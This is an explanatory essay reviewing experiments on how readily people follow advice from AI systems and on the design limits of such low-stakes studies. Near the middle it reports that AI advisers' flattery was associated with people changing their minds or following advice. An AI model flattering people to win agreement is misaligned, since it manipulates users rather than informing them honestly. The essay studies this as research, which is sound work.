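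The fourth experiment also compared the AI adviser with human ones. The researchers recruited 386 adults online and asked some of them to act as advisers, giving them the same instructions as the AI to argue for whichever answer they were assigned. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them, participants' final answers matched the AI adviser's 83 percent of the time and the human adviser's 65 percent of the time.

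In the last conversation, participants adopted the AI's answer 90 percent of the time if it had always been right and 55 percent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent, which was not a significant difference.

This doesn't show that people trust AI more than they trust other people. The label "AI" can affect behaviour by itself, as it did in Naito and Shirado's experiments with boxes, but here the instructions said only "an advisor". Nearly everyone who talked to the AI recognised it as one, but about half of those who talked to a person also thought it was an AI, and they were about as likely to be persuaded as those who guessed correctly.

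The AI seems to have won mainly because it argued better. Its messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59 percent of its conversations, compared with 13 percent for the human advisers. The human advisers had to argue against their own first answer about half the time. They also had no special knowledge of the questions, so a physics teacher would have been a fairer opponent. Even when arguing for the truth, the human advisers said something false, such as that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity", in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the AI. Feedback might show that an adviser who made a false claim had still been right about the answer, but participants had also heard the adviser's reasons.

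### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave call it cognitive surrender when people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task, for example to a calculator, but keep thinking about the problem.

In their first experiment, 359 people attempted seven puzzles, and about two-thirds of the participants could consult an AI assistant. People without the assistant got 46 percent of the answers right. Those who had it got 71 percent right on puzzles where it gave correct answers and 31.5 percent right where it gave wrong ones. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 80 percent of the time.

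The 80 percent figure includes people who would have given the same wrong answer without the assistant, because its wrong answers were the obvious ones that many people give unaided. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. An assistant that answers "10 cents" only confirms what they already thought. Shaw and Nave didn't ask people for an answer before they consulted the assistant, so we can only roughly estimate how often it did harm. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points overall. If it affected only the 53 percent of puzzles on which people consulted the assistant, it led them to miss an answer they would otherwise have gotten right on about 27 percent of those.

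Participants who had the assistant were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77 percent compared with 65 percent for those without it, although the assistant was wrong about half the time. Marcoccia and colleagues found a similar effect in their film quiz. This counts against the idea that people were only being polite or trying to please the experimenter, since neither motive would make them more confident. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain why they followed wrong advice either. In a second experiment, participants who had 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong advice 72 percent of the time when they consulted the assistant, compared with 75 percent for those with no time limit.

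"Surrender" is a strong word for this behaviour. The assistant briefly explained each answer, and we can't tell from the experiment whether participants copied the answer without thinking or read the explanation and found it convincing. They also had no reason to suspect that the researchers had tampered with the assistant. It makes sense for people who have found chatbots good at such puzzles to consult one again, and Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. Still, participants who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, so some of this behaviour probably reflects trust they already had.

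*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses cognitive surrender as a possible danger of presenting AI systems as human-like, but points out that Shaw and Nave didn't test whether human-like features cause it.

### Following personal advice weeks later

All of these questions had a right answer, and participants only had to choose it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied advice that people had to carry out in their own lives. The researchers recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them talked to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. The researchers contacted everyone again two to three weeks later.

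By then, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5 percent of the control group, who had discussed hobbies but also received suggestions from the chatbot. The 16-point gap is a better measure of what was special about the personal advice than the 75.6 percent figure. Nobody checked whether participants had followed the advice, and some may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it.

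Participants whose chatbot had access to their personal details followed its advice slightly more often, 77.7 percent of the time compared with 73.6 percent. The researchers assigned this access at random, so it probably caused the difference. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Their views of its competence and usefulness depended more on the repeated conversations than on whether it had any information about them.

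In the British experiment, participants were also more likely to follow advice that they had rated as surprising. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence that people discount advice far from their own view, because advice can be surprising without contradicting what someone believes. Someone who asks how to sleep better and hears an idea that is new to them may have no opinion to give up. Luettgau and colleagues didn't vary how surprising the advice was, so the surprise may not have caused people to follow it. People who were keen to change may have been both more open to new ideas and more likely to act on them.

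### A benefit that doesn't arrive

Following the advice did not make people happier than talking about hobbies did. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue reported slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, there was no difference. People who said they had followed the advice had improved more than those who hadn't, but this was equally true of people who had followed advice about hobbies. Everyone in the experiment had a conversation, so the experiment can't show whether talking to the chatbot was better than nothing.

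These people were in almost the opposite situation from someone choosing between the two boxes. Someone who takes R can't see a benefit beforehand but might find a dollar inside, whereas someone who has spent 20 minutes discussing a career problem can usually see why the advice might help, and then finds that it doesn't. The disappointing result doesn't make following the advice unreasonable, just as finding R empty doesn't make taking it unreasonable.

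The advice may also have had benefits that the questionnaires couldn't detect. Someone who updates their CV on a chatbot's advice may get a better job six months later, and someone who makes a difficult phone call may be glad of it without scoring higher on a general measure of well-being. The experiment is good evidence that one conversation doesn't produce a large and lasting improvement in how people feel compared with a casual chat, but it is weaker evidence about whether the advice was good.

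### Following only part of the advice

People can also accept part of an AI system's advice, which the two-choice questions didn't allow. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide an imaginary pension among 11 investment products. All of them bore the investment risk in their own workplace pensions. After seeing an AI system's recommended portfolio, they could revise their own. They received a bonus of between 500 and 30,000 won (roughly $20 at most), depending on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

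After receiving the advice, 81 percent of participants changed their portfolios, and 95 percent of those moved towards the recommendation, going about halfway on average. The effect looks smaller in the average distance between participants' portfolios and the recommended one, which fell by 21 percent, from 0.52 to 0.41. This distance was calculated from the shares participants put in each product.

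The distance fell by less than half because people made other changes at the same time. Suppose someone 10 kilometres west of a town is advised to go there, but walks 5 kilometres east and then 5 kilometres north. They have gone half of the recommended distance east, but they are still about 7 kilometres from the town. By a similar calculation, nearly half of the typical revision had nothing to do with the advice. The distance alone therefore understates how willing people were to follow the advice.

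In a task where people could compromise, they gave an AI system's advice an average weight of 0.41, counting those who changed nothing as 0. This is very close to the weight people usually give advice, which averaged 0.39 in Bailey and colleagues' work.

The experiment also tested whether participants were responding to the recommendation itself or having second thoughts. A randomly chosen half received a risky portfolio, and the others received a cautious one that a different model had produced from the same information. The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37 percent of the gap between the two recommendations. Participants evidently moved towards whichever advice they received, without knowing that another AI system would have produced quite different advice.

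Overconfidence may explain some of the resistance. After making their final choice, 27 percent of participants said their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3 percent. Those who were wrong moved 14 percent of the way from their original portfolio to the AI's, compared with 26 percent for everyone else. However, some may have formed this opinion after choosing, to justify having ignored the advice.

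### Convictions and reasons

The experiments differ in what people believed beforehand and in how much the AI system explained. The rows on reasoning questions show only participants who received no feedback:

| Task | View before the advice | Reasons given | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning questions | Very unsure | Conversation | 88–90% adopted the AI's answer |
| Reasoning questions | Confident and correct | Conversation | 38–48% adopted it |
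| Reasoning questions | Confident and correct | None | 16–19% adopted it |
| Puzzles with an obvious wrong answer | Not recorded | Short explanation | 80% gave the AI's wrong answer, when they consulted it |
| Personal problems | Not recorded | Conversation | 76% said they followed the advice |
| Pension portfolio | Own portfolio | None or one paragraph | Moved 41% of the way on average |

Jones and colleagues found in all four experiments that being sure of an answer made people much harder to persuade, but mostly when the answer was correct. People who were confidently wrong gave in nearly as often as those who were less sure. In the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, participants who were nearly certain also stayed, on average, on their own side of 50 percent.

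People's response also seems to depend on the reasons they are given. Students were more than twice as likely to give up a confident answer after a conversation as after a hint. In the pension experiment, adding a paragraph of explanation made a difference so small that it could easily be due to chance. With the paragraph, the gap between the two groups' portfolios was 41 percent of the gap between the recommendations they received. Without it, the figure was 32 percent. The paragraph described the portfolio's balance of risk and return in general terms and couldn't respond to a particular person's doubts. Bad reasons can also put people off. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when it came with a bad justification.

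Flattery, as well as reasons, may influence whether people follow an AI's advice. When Jones and colleagues examined the AI advisers' opening messages, flattery was the only tactic associated with changing people's minds. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people whose chatbot flattered them more were more likely to say they had followed its advice. Neither team varied flattery at random, so people who were already inclined to agree may have written friendlier messages and received friendlier replies.

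## What can low-stakes experiments tell us about reliance on AI advice?

Suppose 40 percent of people take box R when an AI system they trust recommends it. Like Anna, Ben, Carla, Dev and Edith, they may do so for different reasons. Several explanations predict the same behaviour, so the behaviour alone can't show which is right. Economists call this an identification problem.

The table shows how four changes to the experiment should affect the share of people who take R, if they all take it for the same reason:

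| Reason for taking R | All amounts are ten times larger | People learn that the adviser has a poor record | Nobody will find out what R held | The adviser won't learn what they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the adviser | Same or more | Far fewer | Same | Same |
| Curiosity | Fewer | Same or slightly fewer | Far fewer | Same |
| Politeness | Fewer | Same or slightly fewer | Same | Far fewer |
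| Error | Somewhat fewer | Same | Same | Same |
| Indifference to five cents | Far fewer | Same | Same | Same |

Experimenters can best test for trust by varying the adviser's record, and for indifference by varying the amounts of money. Errors are harder to remove, since some people misunderstand the task even when a month's income is at stake. An experimenter could ask people afterwards which box showed more money. Someone who misread the labels would get this wrong, but someone who didn't care about five cents would get it right.

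Privacy is hard to vary convincingly in online experiments because participants may doubt that anyone is watching. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes a design that uses a live video call, so participants know another person can see whether they follow an AI's recommendations. Because the payments give participants no financial reason to care about being seen, any effect of the observer should come from concern about what the observer thinks of them.

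Changing one thing at a time can still mislead researchers if people have mixed motives. Dev took R because trust, curiosity and politeness were worth two cents each to him, which together outweighed the five-cent cost. If an experimenter removes any one of these motives, the other two are worth only four cents and Dev takes L. In a group of people like Dev, a researcher who made the choice private would attribute all of the compliance to politeness. One who hid the contents of R would attribute it all to curiosity, and one who revealed a poor record would attribute it all to trust. Their estimates would add up to 300 percent of the compliance. To avoid this, they would have to test combinations of the changes in a single experiment.

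### Forty percent minus thirty

Now suppose that 30 percent of a comparison group take R when a random device, such as a spinning wheel, points to it. The AI's standing accounts for about 10 of the original 40 percentage points. The other 30 come from whatever leads people to take R when the recommendation contains no information.

The 10 points don't measure the share of people who trust the AI, because some who trust it might have made the same choice on a whim if the wheel had recommended it. If everyone who would follow the wheel would also follow the AI, the AI changed the choices of one in seven of the people who would otherwise have taken L. Some of them may have switched because they were more curious about an AI's recommendation than a wheel's, not because they trusted the AI.

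The estimate is also uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 23 points with 100 people in each group, and from about 3 to 17 points with 400.

Measuring reliance on advice requires knowing how often people would have made the recommended choice anyway. In a brain-scanning experiment reported in *Expert Financial Advice Neurobiologically “Offloads” Financial Decision-Making under Risk*, Engelmann, Capra and colleagues (2009) asked 24 people to choose repeatedly between a guaranteed payment and a lottery with a prize worth $16. On half of the trials, participants saw which option an economist recommended. Their choices matched the recommendation 73 percent of the time when they could see it and 64 percent when they couldn't. The advice therefore raised agreement by about nine percentage points, which is about a quarter of the choices that would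 otherwise have gone against it.

The brain scans don't show why people followed the advice. Activity in several brain regions correlated with the value of the options when there was no advice, but this correlation weakened or disappeared when the advice was visible. Engelmann and colleagues interpret this as people "offloading" the calculation of value to the expert. But people might skip that calculation either because they have good reason to defer or because they have stopped paying attention.

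### People who do whatever an experiment requires

Some people who follow a random device may be trying to be good participants. The psychiatrist Martin Orne came across an extreme form of this while looking for a task that people would refuse to do without hypnosis. He needed one to test whether hypnosis made people more obedient.

*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes a task in which participants added up pairs of neighbouring numbers on sheets of random digits. Each sheet required 224 additions, and each participant received about 2,000 sheets. The experimenter took away the participant's watch and promised to return eventually. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the participant did. In another version, participants picked up a card after each sheet, and every card told them to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces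 and start the next one. They still tended to continue for several hours. When asked afterwards, participants said they had thought it was a test of endurance or something similar.

These trials show that people may follow an instruction with no apparent benefit because they assume the researcher has a purpose. The trials were informal, with three or four people in each group, so they don't show how common this behaviour is.

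Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that suggest to participants what an experiment is meant to show. These cues can have effects of their own. In one experiment, participants spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich. Some first signed alarming release forms and had a panic button. The others were told that they were a control group for a study of sensory deprivation. The two groups differed in the direction Orne predicted on 13 of 14 measures, although neither had experienced any sensory deprivation.

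In the two-box experiment, "take R" could be such a cue, because participants may wonder why the researcher would include an adviser if nobody was supposed to listen. But demand effects don't always increase compliance. Orne suspected that when the researcher's expectation is too obvious, some people tend to do the opposite to try to be honest.

One of Orne's tests was to describe an experiment to people without running it and ask them to behave as if they had taken part. If they produce the expected result, demand characteristics could explain it. This test would be less useful for the boxes, because someone could correctly predict that people will take R simply by thinking about what a trusted adviser might know. Researchers can also ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was about, but neither side wants to discard the data, so both have a reason to pretend that the participants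 didn't guess its purpose. Orne called this a "pact of ignorance".

Researchers can also look at when an effect appears. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI system that sometimes withheld its advice. The instructions described this favourably, which might have encouraged participants to accept the advice they did receive. If so, acceptance should have risen immediately. Before the system first withheld advice, however, experts who had read these instructions accepted its advice only 3.9 percentage points more often than those who hadn't, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.784). This is weak evidence against a demand effect. The figures imply a standard error of about 14 points, so an effect of 20 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

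### Trusting the researcher instead of the adviser

Participants may want to please the researcher, but they may also comply because they trust the researcher. In *Social control in the psychological experiment* (1965), Orne and Evans asked students in Sydney to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of concentrated nitric acid with a bare hand, and throw the acid at an assistant. An invisible glass screen protected the students from the snake, the students washed their hands immediately after touching the acid, and the researchers secretly replaced the acid with a harmless liquid before anyone threw it.

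Five of six hypnotised students attempted all three tasks, as did all six students who were pretending to be hypnotised. In a group that was neither hypnotised nor pretending, five of six attempted both tasks with acid. Almost all who complied said afterwards that they had felt quite safe, because responsible scientists would not let them come to harm. Some thought someone had removed the snake's venom, and one thought the assistant was an illusion made with mirrors.

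University colleagues who saw the tasks outside the experiment refused even to take the coin out of the acid. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers' manner suggested that the colleagues could refuse. When students received similar signals, three of six still reached for the snake, but only one attempted the tasks with acid.

Orne and Holland (1968), in *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions*, applied the same idea to Milgram's obedience experiments. The experimenter stayed calm while the supposed victim screamed, and they thought this could have led participants to conclude that nobody was really being hurt. They compared the situation to a magician asking a volunteer to release a guillotine blade onto another volunteer's neck. Obedience in Milgram's experiments fell from 66 percent when the victim was in another room to 30 percent when participants had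 to hold the victim's hand. They suggested this may be because a nearby victim was more convincing. They had no direct evidence that participants had seen through the deception, but they complained that Milgram hadn't reported any evidence that participants believed it.

A participant who pours orange juice into a plant at a robot's request may assume that the researchers don't mind. Participants in a study of AI advice may likewise assume that the researchers wouldn't have given them a useless AI. These people are relying, possibly for good reasons, on the researchers' judgement rather than the robot's or the AI's. Comparing an AI with a random device, such as a wheel, should remove much of this effect, because both groups have the same reason to trust the researchers. Some of the effect will remain if participants think that researchers would test an AI only if it worked but might use a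 wheel for any purpose.

### Advice made wrong by design

To test whether people notice an AI's mistakes, researchers need an AI that makes them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, for example, used a language model instructed to argue for false answers. Participants' expectations come from outside the experiment, where AI advice is usually better.

Suppose a chatbot normally gets 90 percent of a certain kind of question right, while a person working alone gets 60 percent right. Researchers alter the chatbot so it is right only half the time. A person who always accepts its answers loses 10 percentage points of accuracy in the laboratory but gains 30 everywhere else. Even if they could never tell the altered chatbot from the normal one, accepting every answer would be better than working alone unless more than three-quarters of the questions were answered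 by altered chatbots.

The economist in the brain-scanning experiment also gave advice that was poor by design. Participants read about his degrees, his publications and his consulting for NASA and the Federal Reserve. He then recommended the certain payment whenever it was worth at least $3.20, so he would have recommended $3.20 over a 99 percent chance of $16. Techdirt's *People Tend To Follow The Advice Of Experts* (2009), a commentary on the experiment, objected that he wouldn't normally give such bad advice, so it could still be rational to trust him. This trust is a more serious problem if real experts often give bad advice, but the experiment didn't measure how often they do.

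Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) make a more general version of this objection in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that researchers can call a decision biased only if participants had enough information, in principle, to work out the best choice. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about people's shortcomings, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

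Hullman and colleagues give the example of an imaginary study in which an AI predicts whether flights will be late. Participants know that it is right 80 percent of the time, but not how often flights are late. They lose the same amount for booking a late flight as for refusing one that is on time. Suppose the AI is equally accurate for late and on-time flights, and it predicts a delay. If half of all flights are late, there is an 80 percent chance that the prediction is right, and participants shouldn't book. If only 5 percent are late, the chance is about 17 percent, and they should. Someone who books anyway may be ignoring good advice, or may just think that delays are rare. Hullman and colleagues call the performance that people lose because their initial expectations differ from those the researchers assumed "prior loss."

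The way researchers count mistakes can also exaggerate overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 studies, of which 10 counted every wrong answer that matched the AI's as overreliance, even if the participant had chosen that answer before seeing the advice. Suppose 100 people see wrong advice on a two-choice question. Forty had already chosen the wrong answer and keep it, and 15 of the other 60 switch to it. By this measure, overreliance is 55 percent, but the advice misled only 25 percent of those who had first chosen the right answer.

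Experiments that give deliberately wrong advice can still show how vulnerable people are when a system fails or someone tampers with it. The excuse that AI advice is usually good is also weaker once feedback has shown participants that this adviser is bad.

### Long sessions and flat fees

Participants in studies of AI advice often answer between 20 and 50 similar questions in a row, and may stop checking the advice because they are tired. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this with 47 people. Each participant read 50 short biographies, saw an AI's prediction of each person's occupation, and then chose from a list of five occupations. The AI made one mistake in every block of five. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did them in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. Some in each group also saw which words had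 influenced the prediction.

Participants generally spent less time on each biography as the study went on, and agreed more often with the AI's wrong predictions. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that this agreement rose from about 47 to 60 percent in the single-session group. Fatigue could explain this, but people may also have come to trust the AI more as they got used to it.

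The short sessions should have separated these explanations, but they didn't clearly reduce overreliance. In one analysis, participants in the short-session group agreed with wrong predictions more often, though a comparison of individual participants' rates found no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues point out that people found ten sessions annoying, so this version may have been no less tiring. With about 12 people in each of the four conditions, one person could change a condition's result by about eight percentage points. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether long studies exaggerate overreliance. If someone makes only one choice, fatigue can't explain why they take R.

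How studies pay participants may be a bigger problem. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers, published up to November 2023, on AI-assisted decisions by online workers. Of the 88 that described how they paid participants, 41 mentioned only a fixed payment. Eight papers did not mention incentives, and only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected the results. Researchers rarely explained how they chose the amounts.

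Harrison complained that bidders in auction experiments lost very little by making mistakes. Participants who receive a fixed payment lose nothing by making mistakes, and they may gain by being careless. Someone paid $2.50 for a task makes $7.50 an hour by working carefully for 20 minutes, or $15 an hour by accepting every suggestion and finishing in 10. An experimenter might describe this as excessive trust in AI, though the participant may have no opinion of the AI.

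Bonuses don't necessarily solve the problem of low stakes, since they are often only a few cents per correct answer. Kaur and colleagues found conflicting evidence on whether the amount matters. One study found that rewards affected overreliance, while another found that the amount at stake did not affect how much people trusted a model. The studies used different tasks and measured different things, so both findings may be right.

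### From a few cents to medicine and finance

Low-stakes experiments could easily overstate how much people rely on AI in important decisions. Participants have little to lose and often know little about the subject, whereas a doctor deciding whether to accept an AI's diagnosis has relevant training and could harm a patient or lose their licence by making the wrong choice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 of the 22 studies used laypeople or online workers, about 45 percent used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven simulated the AI system.

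Telling participants that a decision is important doesn't create real stakes. In one task in *More Isn't Always Better*, the researchers asked participants to predict whether a defendant would reoffend and reminded them of the task's real-world significance. The researchers note that high-stakes framing is widely thought to make people rely less on AI advice. But participants knew that no defendant would go to prison because of their answer. Their behaviour shows how people respond to being told that the stakes are high, which may differ from how they respond when they have something to lose.

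Experiments could also understate reliance, because participants have usually just met the adviser and have little else to do. A clerk who handles 200 cases a day and has used the same system for two years has much less time for each decision, and may have stopped checking most of them. Mistakes also take longer to find when they are rare. If half of an AI's answers are wrong and each takes two minutes to check, finding a mistake takes about four minutes on average. If one in 500 is wrong, it takes nearly 17 hours. People who catch many mistakes in the laboratory might therefore miss almost all of them at work, even though each one could matter far more.

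These problems matter less if the aim is to understand everyday use of AI. People ask chatbots how to word a message or which film to watch, and they may lose no more by following bad advice than participants do in an experiment. But if a million people each lost five cents a day by following bad suggestions, each would lose about $18 a year, and together they would lose about $18 million. Small gains from good suggestions add up too, so we would need to compare the gains with the losses before calling such reliance harmful.

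A wider range of tasks would make the results easier to generalise. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses 30 existing decision tasks, most of them from leading researchers in behavioural and experimental economics, and gives each participant ten at random. The researchers committed to the whole set in advance, so they couldn't pick only the tasks most likely to show an effect. The results therefore depend less on one unusual puzzle, but all of the tasks still take place in an experiment.

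If researchers randomly assign people to an AI or a wheel and the two groups' behaviour differs by more than chance would explain, we can conclude that something about the AI affected their choices, even if the stakes were tiny. The direction of an effect often generalises, especially when there is a clear reason for it. For example, people should be less willing to follow an adviser after learning that it has often been wrong, whether they are choosing between boxes or treatments.

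But even the direction of an effect can change with the people or the setting. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, when an AI withheld some of its advice, experts became more willing to accept the rest, but people who considered themselves less expert became less willing. Ferry passengers were more likely to follow a man's advice after he disclosed his bonus, but people who imagined a doctor disclosing a similar interest were not more likely to follow the doctor's advice.

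The size of an effect is much harder to carry over to high-stakes decisions. The South Korean employees who moved partway towards an AI system's recommended portfolio were dividing an imaginary pension. People investing their real savings might follow the advice less because they have more to lose, or more because they are afraid to rely on their own judgement. Similarly, a hospital can't use the rate at which participants accepted wrong answers to Shaw and Nave's puzzles to estimate how many wrong diagnoses its doctors would accept.
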